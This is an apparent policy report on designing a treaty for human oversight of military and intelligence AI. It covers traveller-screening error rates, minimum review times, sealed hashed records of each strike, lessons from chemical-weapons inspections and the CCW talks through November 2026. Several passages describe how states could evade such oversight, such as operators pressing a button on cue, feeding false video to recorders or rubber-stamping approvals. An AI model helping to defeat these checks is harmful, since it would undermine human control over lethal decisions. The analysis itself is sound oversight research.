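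The European Court of Human Rights has rules for selectors, the search terms that agencies apply to intercepted data. The UK and the Netherlands argued that having to justify selectors in the authorisation would seriously limit bulk interception. The court accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, but required the authorisation to identify at least the types of selector to be used. For a selector linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, the agency must record why using it is necessary and proportionate, and someone else must verify that justification before the selector is used. British analysts already wrote such justifications, which were open to audit, but nobody had to approve them in advance.

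A machine-learning model may have no list of search terms for the authorising body to approve. It might flag a traveller by combining hundreds of details, none of them suspicious alone. The treaty would need an equivalent check, in which the body approves the kinds of data the model uses, what it is supposed to predict, its measured error rates and the score at which it flags someone.

The EU's Court of Justice was stricter about models. Its ruling on passenger data bars "black box" machine learning for assigning risk scores, according to *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release from Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament. The news site EU Reporter describes the ban as covering self-learning systems. Opacity and self-learning are different problems, because a model can be impossible to interpret even if it never changes after training. A treaty could address both by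 requiring a person to approve any change to the model's criteria and requiring the program to show reviewers which facts raised a score.

### Screening a million travellers

Suppose an agency screens a million travellers, of whom 100 are of genuine interest. Its program detects 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 people correctly and 9,999 incorrectly. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, even though the program seems very accurate.

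A clause requiring a person to review every flag would leave the agency free to decide how carefully to review each one. The table assumes that the travellers arrive over one week and each analyst works 40 hours.

| Time for each flag | Total review time | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56 hours | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 1,683 hours | 43 |

Israeli officers allegedly spent twenty seconds on each name. In that time, an analyst could notice that a birth date doesn't match, but couldn't find out whether an unusual route has an innocent explanation. An agency with two analysts would have to work at about that speed to comply with the clause. The treaty would therefore need to set a minimum review time here, as it would for targeting, and require agencies to have enough staff for the number of flags.

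Agencies could reasonably object that many flags are obvious mistakes that don't deserve ten minutes. A quick check could come first. If it cleared 80% of the flags and analysts spent ten minutes on each of the others, the total would fall to about 393 hours, enough work for ten analysts. A treaty could allow this provided the quick check could only clear people, not confirm a flag.

Changing the program could save even more time. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of travellers instead of 1%, there would be about 1,100 flags, and a ten-minute review of each would take 183 hours. The agency might lower the rate by raising the score needed for a flag, but the program would then probably miss more of the people the agency was looking for. A senior official should answer for that choice, as with targeting software.

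Even if analysts cleared 95% of the wrongly flagged travellers, about 500 innocent people would remain under suspicion, five times the number of correct flags. An analyst's overall accuracy is also misleading, because someone who cleared everybody without looking would be right 99% of the time. Tests of analysts should therefore separately count the people of interest they wrongly clear.

### Analysis

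The passenger data directive requires a person to review every automated match individually, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The Court of Justice added that governments must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. These rules are the closest existing law to what an intelligence treaty needs, but the directive covers terrorism and serious crime rather than intelligence work in general, and it sets no minimum review time.

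For the traveller program, the criteria could include whether the records belong to the right person, which facts produced the score, and whether any evidence from outside the program supports it. Analysts should also be able to open the original material. An analyst who reads in an AI summary that a man is "planning an attack" must be able to check his messages and find that he was discussing a chess game.

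Reviewers also need to know what their tools tend to get wrong. Horsley found that the New Zealand agencies' guidance on AI was spread across their document systems and that some documents could have explained the risks better. The agencies were already improving the documents and had set up an expert group whose tasks include creating a central record of the AI systems in use. A treaty could require such a record, with an up-to-date account of each tool's known faults.

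Journalists need extra protection. The European Court of Human Rights found that British law violated freedom of expression partly because it did not require a judge or similar body to approve search terms known to be connected to a journalist. A rule about search terms is not enough for AI, because a program that maps who talks to whom could expose a journalist's source without anyone searching for either of them. The treaty should require independent approval before an analyst uses any result that exposes a journalist's source.

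### Sharing

An agency that sends a name abroad loses much of its control over how that name is used. Under the Big Brother Watch judgment, domestic law must set out when an agency may send bulk intercepts to another country. The sending state must ensure that the recipient can store the material securely and will restrict further disclosure, and an independent body must have some control over transfers. The recipient's protections need not match the sender's, and the sender need not obtain an assurance before every transfer.

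These rules would not prevent an uncertain AI result from being accepted as fact. Suppose an agency puts a woman on its watchlist because its program scored her as a possible extremist, and tells two allies about the result. Each ally adds her name to its own watchlist without recording why. A fourth country sees her name on three lists and takes this as three independent confirmations, although all three entries come from the same score.

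To prevent this, a treaty could require agencies to label any result that AI produced and attach its date and known error rate. They would also have to keep a list of recipients and send them corrections, which the recipients would have to apply.

### Action and redress

At the last stage, officials use the result to refuse a visa, make an arrest or add a name to a watchlist. The treaty could prohibit any seriously harmful action based solely on an AI output, much as the AI Act does for face recognition by the police. Adding someone to a watchlist should count as an action, because other officials may act on the list without knowing how the name got there. A named official should approve each entry, and the entry should expire unless someone reviews it. If an agency passes a name to the armed forces as a possible target, the treaty's rules on targeting software should also apply.

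The two European courts differ on how much a wrongly flagged person must be able to find out. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the EU court held that once the administrative procedure is over, travellers must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The European Court of Human Rights does not require agencies to notify people of bulk interception, but anyone who suspects that an agency has intercepted their messages must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy the material. The court thought this could work better than notification, because a national security exception might leave a duty to notify with little practical effect.

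People can use a complaints system only if they suspect something, and a traveller who is questioned twice may blame bad luck. The Council of Europe's 2022 working draft has a partial solution to this problem. A publicly funded advocate would defend the privacy of people under surveillance before the authorising and oversight bodies, without those people knowing. An advocate could not argue 10,098 cases, but could challenge the program's error rate before the agency used the program and examine a sample of its flags.

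### The treaty that stalled in 2018

The 2022 working draft began as an attempt at a UN surveillance treaty. In 2015, Germany and Brazil persuaded the UN Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur on privacy, as GPIL's *No need for legal instrument on electronic surveillance and privacy* (2018) recounts. The rapporteur, Joseph Cannataci, consulted police forces, intelligence overseers, technology companies and campaigners. In January 2018 he published a draft instrument that could have served as guidelines, a model for national laws or a binding treaty. The consultations also covered the idea of an international panel of judges and a warrant for obtaining data across borders.

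Governments rejected the UN privacy rapporteur's proposal for negotiations on surveillance oversight in March 2018. Ermert (2018), in *UN Rapporteur For Privacy Rebuffed On Surveillance Oversight Negotiations*, reports that the United States, China and the EU opposed international consultations. The US delegate argued that each country's surveillance framework was "complex and different" and that a new instrument could have unforeseen consequences for privacy and public safety. The United States and China also thought a treaty process would exceed the rapporteur's mandate. Even Brazil, speaking for the countries that had sponsored the mandate, including Germany, considered a binding instrument unnecessary because human rights law already protected privacy.

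Cannataci replied that the relevant articles of human rights law state a right in just 37 words but do not amount to a legal framework. His point was fair and applies even more strongly to AI, since nobody could work out from those articles how long an analyst should spend on a flag. But he did not address the governments' unwillingness to accept more detailed limits.

The draft faced other obstacles. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2018) acknowledges that it was not assured of majority support. Campaigners feared that some governments would use negotiations to weaken existing protections, and European governments were waiting for court rulings on surveillance. Intelligence officials said that some countries with advanced laws already complied with 90% of the draft, but wanted more practical rules on targeted and bulk surveillance.

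That last disagreement would come up again in talks on AI. In the 2022 version, reasonable suspicion is the only ground for a surveillance warrant. The European Court of Human Rights considers that test less relevant to bulk interception, which agencies use to find threats they don't yet know about. Screening a million travellers likewise starts without suspicion of any particular person, so the draft would probably prohibit it. Governments would be more likely to support a treaty that permitted screening but limited its errors, though such a treaty would disappoint campaigners who oppose even accurate mass surveillance.

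### Convention 108+

In October 2018, Cannataci called on countries to join an existing treaty instead, Convention 108+, according to the Council of Europe's *UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy calls on countries* (2018). It is the modernised version of a 1981 data protection treaty that is also open to countries outside Europe. The old version lets governments exclude whole areas such as national security by making a declaration, but the new one doesn't, as the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025) explain. Governments may restrict particular provisions for national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate, but they must still provide independent and effective review.

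This is a better model for a treaty on intelligence AI than the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention. However, governments may restrict Article 9, which includes people's right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. The convention therefore guarantees that someone will oversee the agency, but not that a person will check its software's assessment of a traveller. An AI treaty would have to require that check.

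Convention 108+ was also not yet in force when Moldova ratified it on 15 May 2026. Moldova was the 34th of the 38 states needed, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

### Foreigners

Intelligence agencies mostly watch foreigners, but the privacy protections in the US memorandum refer to American citizens. Convention 108+ protects people whatever their nationality or residence. The 2022 working draft uses similar wording, but its explanatory note refers to everyone "in the jurisdiction of a State", which might not include someone abroad whose messages that state's agencies intercept.

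Governments will not agree to treat every foreigner like a citizen. They have good reason to spy on foreign armies, so the working draft requires no warrant for surveillance of serving foreign soldiers and intelligence officers. A treaty could let countries apply different approval rules to foreigners while requiring the same standard of review for everyone. Governments would accept this more easily than equal privacy rights, because an agency gains nothing by mistaking a foreign engineer for a terrorist.

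### Intelligence from other services

An agency might avoid the treaty's limits by asking an ally for results it could not lawfully produce itself. In the Big Brother Watch case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled 12 to 5 that Britain's rules on requesting intercepts from foreign services were adequate, partly because they prevented such evasion. In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021) argued that the same safeguards should apply as when a state intercepts communications itself, including prior authorisation.

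The dissenting judges' approach makes more sense for AI. An analyst can read an intercepted message from an ally and judge what it means, but a risk score from an ally's program is much harder to assess without the data or model behind it. The treaty could require agencies to treat such a score only as a lead until their own analysts found independent support for it. If an ally warned that an attack was planned for the next day, the agency could take temporary measures, such as searching a passenger's luggage, and complete its review of the score afterwards.

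### Secrecy towards the overseer

If the public can't see how an agency uses AI, independent overseers must be able to. Convention 108+ allows governments to restrict a data protection authority's power to investigate national security work, which leaves some doubt about what overseers can do. The Dutch intelligence oversight body, CTIVD (2021), maintains that such exceptions may never affect the independence and effectiveness of oversight. A treaty could remove the doubt by requiring each party to give at least one independent body full access.

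Canada comes close to this. Its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is entitled to see all information held by the agencies it reviews, including classified and privileged information but not Cabinet confidences, according to its *Review of the Communications Security Establishment's Targeting Activities* (2026). NSIRA's separate *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025.

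Overseers would need to test AI as well as see documents about it. They could run the traveller program on invented passengers, for example, changing only a passenger's nationality to see whether the score rose. That takes technical staff and a working copy of the program, which a company that built it might refuse to provide on grounds of commercial secrecy. The treaty could require agencies to secure overseers' access to the program in their contracts. Overseers may also need their own AI tools, since nobody can read millions of log entries. Australia's inspector-general, IGIS (2026), did not yet use AI for oversight but had begun exploring possible uses within the office.

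Intelligence from allies is harder for overseers to access. Services commonly share it on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else, and some treat their own overseers as outsiders under that condition. The treaty could specify that a party's oversight body never counts as an outsider, although allies that had not joined might then share less.

Agencies could still publish some information about their use of AI. A Canadian advisory group urged security agencies in 2024 to publish detailed descriptions of their current and planned uses. Two of the agencies agreed that transparency was important but told the group that their security mandates limited what they could disclose, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. Horsley dealt with this problem by writing a classified report for officials and publishing a summary without technical or operational details. A treaty could require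 a similar summary every year, including the number of people each agency's programs flagged, the number its analysts cleared and the average time they spent. Figures covering a whole year and several programs would reveal little about how to avoid any one program, though agencies may argue that even these would help an adversary.

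## How could compliance be checked?

A yearly summary of how an agency uses AI will reassure other governments only if they have reason to believe it. Claims about weapons are also hard to check. About 40 countries have armed drones, and as Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the same aircraft could attack by remote control or under its own computer's control. The only difference may be in the software. Gubrud notes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that inspectors could reasonably assume a drone was autonomous if it had neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator. But finding a radio link would not prove that the drone always waited for a command.

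Inspecting the software would not be enough to verify compliance. Altmann expects armed forces to reject such inspections as too intrusive, and an army that allowed one could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Targeting and intelligence programs are even harder to inspect because they can run on ordinary computers. Inspectors would also need to know how people used the software, such as whether an officer had enough time and information to reject a proposed target, and most of the evidence for that is in classified logs.

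### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession as well as use, and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Parties declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors check them. By 2015 they had completed 3,000 inspections of the chemical industry, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reports that those states have destroyed all of it.

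A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The council has 41 members (NTI, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), so 31 would have to object. Under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a single objection would block the inspection.

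Syria still cheated. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but inspectors could never confirm that its declaration was complete. In June 2026 the United Nations reported that undeclared chemical munitions had been found, along with rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's had helped with 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

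The inspectors' suspicions were correct but could be proved only after a change of government. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to this kind of cheating, because deleting a log is much easier than hiding a stock of rockets. Some evidence would therefore have to leave the government's control soon after each event.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification, and negotiations to add a binding protocol collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the convention still deserves much of the credit for preventing the spread of biological weapons. This is difficult to prove because armies had other reasons to avoid these weapons, which are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union also secretly ran a large programme after joining the convention.

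The convention's history also shows the risk of leaving verification for later. A working group has spent four years discussing how to strengthen the convention, and in August 2026 its members still disagreed about parts of the text on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) said the group had only five negotiating days left to finish its report.

### Weapons reviews and published policies

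Parties to Additional Protocol I must already review the legality of new weapons, so the treaty could start by making governments exchange their review procedures. Each government would describe how it tests an autonomous weapon, what error rate it accepts and which changes trigger a new review. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the cost of assessing these systems gives states a strong incentive to share information. A small country could adopt test methods it couldn't afford to develop itself.

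This exchange would expose a government that had no review process or never retested a weapon after a software update, but not whether a particular weapon had passed an honest review, because each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. A government could evade the duty by testing a drone only in clear weather over empty ground, or by changing the software after the review.

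Countries that import weapons have more reason to test them rigorously. The Future Society, a think tank, says buyers in Africa often cannot independently check the software functions that affect targeting. It suggests making such checks a condition of purchase and developing regional centres to carry them out. A buyer could then refuse a drone that fired without its operator's command. These checks would not help with weapons that states build for themselves, which include most of the weapons that worry their rivals.

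Published policies are easier to check. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09 and see that it doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a treaty that did require this would put the United States in obvious breach until it changed the directive. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that an army must fit an autonomous weapon into its doctrine, training and organisation, which may produce more public evidence. But a government can keep the important rules in a classified annex, as NSPM-11 allows, or publish a good policy and ignore it.

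### Sealed records of each attack

The most developed proposal avoids inspecting software and checks attacks after they happen. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. Their treaty would require a person to select every target, with narrow exceptions such as defence against incoming missiles. The scheme would work as follows:

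1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
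3. A sealed device on the console stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public. It immediately sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact. If a person ordered the attack, the command must have an earlier time than the shot.
4. An international treaty organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections. The army keeps the records themselves.
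5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack. It recalculates the hash and compares it with the code it collected.

Suppose a drone destroys a lorry at 14:03 and villagers say the lorry was carrying food. If the army later edited the video to add weapons, its hash would no longer match the original. If the army had no record for 14:03, it would have to explain why.

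The organisation could check attacks chosen at random or those that raise suspicion. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that were too fast for a person, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. The recording equipment should be cheap by military standards, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

A serious limit of the scheme is that it cannot detect a record that was misleading from the start. A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it. An army could let software choose the target and have an operator press a button on cue. It could also feed the recorder false video, leave some drones unregistered or blame missing records on enemy fire. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that weapons that destroy themselves in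 an attack need a modified procedure. Gubrud and Altmann are too optimistic in saying that a leak of the codes would reveal nothing useful, because the times alone would show how many attacks an army had made and when.

The scheme would need changes to fit a treaty that allowed some autonomous attacks. Before launching a drone that might lose its radio link, a commander could seal a record of the permitted targets, area and duration, and deposit the hash. Nobody could widen the limits afterwards to excuse a mistake.

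For targeting software, each record could include what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. If the deposited codes also identified each reviewer by a pseudonym, the organisation could spot some problems without opening any files. For example, it could see that one officer had given ninety approvals in an hour, an average of 40 seconds each. This would make it harder to present approval without real review as oversight, though an army could still divide the approvals among invented officers.

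### Incident reports and wreckage

The treaty could require parties to report unintended attacks and serious failures of oversight by a deadline. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar system inside the Pentagon. International reports could reveal a fault in a drone used by several armies. But governments can easily evade the requirement by not reporting an incident, or by blaming the operator or the enemy, as President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school in Minab.

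Reports therefore need outside checks. Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. They also want an independent monitor like the campaigner-run Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which has become the de facto verification system for two treaties. Insiders may be the only witnesses to a failure in an intelligence agency. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Violations by a targeting cell of a few officers could therefore be hard to detect this way.

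Wreckage can also provide evidence. Kallenborn proposes examining captured drones for flight logs, images and signs of how they operated. If a drone had no means of receiving commands, it probably attacked autonomously. A simple sensor can trigger an attack without a specialised AI chip, so the absence of a chip is not the strong evidence against autonomous capability that Kallenborn takes it to be. Armies can also hinder inspection by encrypting a drone's data or making the drone destroy itself.

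Inspecting a drone, even an intact one, may reveal only what it could do, not how it was used. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it in this way, but accepted that Turkish systems could have the technology. A sealed record of the attack could have helped settle the dispute.

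### Inspectors with security clearance

Few governments would let foreign inspectors read their targeting logs or watchlists. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure other states may also reveal secrets to them.

As a compromise, each party could give a domestic body full access and have it report to the treaty organisation. The body would answer fixed questions without disclosing targets or sources, such as how many decisions each reviewer made in a day, whether the agency tested its reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations, and how many of those they missed. This arrangement would suit intelligence agencies best, since their mistakes rarely leave wreckage or other public evidence.

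There is no close precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to have a National Authority, but a legal text on Indian Kanoon describes that body's role as liaison with the OPCW and other parties. The OPCW has its own inspectors. Canada's and New Zealand's intelligence overseers have more of the necessary independence and access, but they answer to domestic institutions.

A government could evade this system by appointing loyalists to the domestic body, understaffing it or failing to mention some programs. Depositing hashes of the agency's logs would at least stop it from rewriting them undetected before an inspection. Foreign experts could watch the domestic body test a program on invented travellers, which would let them judge its methods without seeing real intelligence. Other governments would still have to trust that the tested program was the one the agency actually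 used.

### Confidence-building measures

Some measures would reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and basic details of their remotely controlled weapons and accept visits to bases and military exercises. The model is the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. If observers saw 12 operators controlling 200 drones that each responded independently to events, they would have good reason to ask what the software was doing. However, an army could avoid raising that suspicion by flying fewer drones during the visit.

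States could also start using sealed records before they agreed on a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. An army that kept such records could disprove a false accusation without publishing everything it knew about the attack. But it could also withhold any records that were damaging, so a voluntary scheme would be better at disproving false accusations than at detecting violations.

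### What research on AI agreements can contribute

Recent research on verifying AI agreements mostly addresses a different problem, namely how to find out whether a country is secretly training or running very powerful models. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
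- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

These methods are meant for operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden computing facilities becomes intractable as the facilities get smaller. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A drone can choose its targets with a much smaller computer that is light enough to carry.

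Several other proposals have similar limits. An article in War on the Rocks proposes tamper-evident records of chip use for AI laboratories and large computing clusters. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, would regulate models and their training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. Even if these checks worked perfectly, none would show whether an officer had looked at a recent photograph before approving a strike.

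CSET's *AI Verification* considers how to establish whether a military drone contains AI and which functions the AI could control. Such checks would help to enforce a ban on certain capabilities, but they would not show how an army had used a drone that could operate under either human or AI control.

Some of the techniques could still be useful. Under several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, inspectors would rerun a declared computation to check that it happened as claimed. Investigators could rerun a targeting program on the data saved before a strike to check that the recommendation in the record came from the program. The army would have to preserve the exact version of the software.

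*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that refuse to follow instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. A targeting agent might refuse to send coordinates to an aircraft until a reviewer had spent the required time on them. This could prevent careless violations, but a government that wanted to cheat could install a different agent.

### Is a treaty useless if nobody can verify it?

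The argument for strong verification is that a state that keeps its promise could lose a war to one that doesn't. Altmann accepts this and adds that fear of secret cheating can make honest parties cheat too. Verification is also a practical obstacle in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. It was a major point of contention when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence has called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but also recommended looking for ways to verify it.

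Many arms control agreements do without verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. That doesn't show that these agreements worked, but Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, none of which has compliance measures.

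The treaty on cluster munitions is a more mixed example. Wan and colleagues argue that it has made using these weapons more damaging to a country's reputation, but Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used them. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025, and Lithuania and four other countries withdrew from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, according to the protective equipment company Ouvry. These countries left openly, so better inspections would not have kept them in.

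The bans that have lasted best cover weapons that armies can easily do without, but the speed of autonomous weapons could decide a battle between two advanced armies. Gubrud and Altmann argue, however, that the most powerful systems would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This is probably true of a large new swarm, but less so of a software update for drones that an army already flies.

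The more a party could gain by breaking a rule, the more verification that rule needs. An army that tests its reviewers and gives them recent photographs will probably hit fewer wrong buildings, whatever its enemy does, so rules on testing and training could do some good even if nobody could verify them. Minimum review times are harder to accept on trust because they slow an army down. Sealed records matter most for a limit on autonomous attacks, because that limit could put an army at a serious disadvantage.

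Waiting for perfect verification could also mean having no treaty. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

### Consequences of a breach

The chemical convention's article on *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* sets out a graduated response. The Executive Council can ask a party to correct a problem by a deadline. If the party doesn't, the conference of all parties can suspend its rights under the treaty. The conference can also recommend collective measures for serious violations, and it must refer the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

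According to Trapp, the OPCW resolved many early failures with informal clarifications, technical help and specific targets. The system struggled once chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England, divided its members. Syria lost its treaty rights only in 2021, years after the attack on Ghouta. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would have another weakness, because the United States, Russia and China could veto any action against themselves.

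Violations of an AI treaty would also be harder to recognise than a sarin attack, because the only sign might be a missing file. The treaty could therefore make failure to keep or produce a record a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate with verification can count as a sign of a violation. Some records will genuinely be lost in a war, so a state should be questioned about a single missing file and penalised only if there is a pattern.

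The first penalty could be an order to stop using the system until its reviewers had passed new tests. If the government refused, other parties could suspend its voting rights and then stop selling it drones, components and targeting software. Export limits would hurt the United States or China far less than a country that imports its technology.

Gubrud and Altmann would also require each party to punish violations under its own law. That could deter an officer from switching off a recorder to hide a mistake, but a government that had ordered the recorders off would probably not prosecute anyone for obeying. The treaty organisation would therefore need the right to publish its findings without that government's consent.

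## Why is there no treaty, and what routes remain?

Governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on human oversight of military and intelligence AI, so they have not had to decide how to punish breaches of one. They have come closest in the CCW, the UN's convention on conventional weapons, where talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In November 2026 its 128 parties again failed to start treaty negotiations. The talks leave out intelligence agencies and most targeting software, but they are still the best test of whether powerful states would accept binding rules, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part.

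### Twelve years of talks

The CCW is a framework to which the parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It has five, the newest from 2003. The parties' instructions to the people discussing autonomous weapons have become more ambitious, but slowly.

| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" |
| 2016 | Set up the Group of Governmental Experts |
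| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first two rows come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and the third from a UN document (2022). Progress between these dates was often hard to see. After the 2018 annual meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018) complained that the talks would continue "with no clear objective". In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked discussions in the expert group, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022).

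Fourteen of the participants, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, wanted to move faster and submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol in 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). That autumn, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW instead gave its experts until 2026 to formulate elements, with ten days of meetings a year. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described this as a "low level of ambition". The Dutch government, which chaired the group, was more positive. Its briefing for other diplomats, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, pointed out that the group had never had three years before and could now concentrate on producing a text.

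In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the total was 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, making up a majority of the convention's members. Much of the increase came in March 2026, when 26 countries backed the idea for the first time.

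Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, has an interest in finding support for a binding instrument, but it also reported that 13 of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March favoured one, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Support was therefore weaker among the governments most involved in the drafting than among states in general.

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair told them their task was to formulate elements by consensus, "[n]othing less, but also nothing more" (UN transcript, 2026). The 76 countries had backed the text before the United States and Russia weakened it, so their support did not automatically extend to the final version.

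### What happened in November

The parties had to decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16–20 November in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their plan left any prohibitions for the negotiators to decide. Magnus Løvold, who writes a pro-treaty newsletter on the talks, describes the plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

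Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on 29 October to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

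Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference in a procedural dispute over when observers could speak, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Its main target was the European Union, an observer that has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The week before, a Russian delegate had accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion". Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and the whole segment to stop if any party complained about what they said. Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

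Russian objections to observers forced CCW parties to hold their annual meetings informally in 2023 and 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggests that such disputes made countries reluctant to preside over the Review Conference. The Eastern European Group gave up its right to nominate a president, and a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took the job.

When the delegates reached the main question, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor. The title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that all of them wanted binding rules, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as supporting such an instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about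 three-quarters of the parties.

The majority then conceded step by step. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | State of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main provisions are all in square brackets, meaning that nobody has agreed to them |
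| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements |
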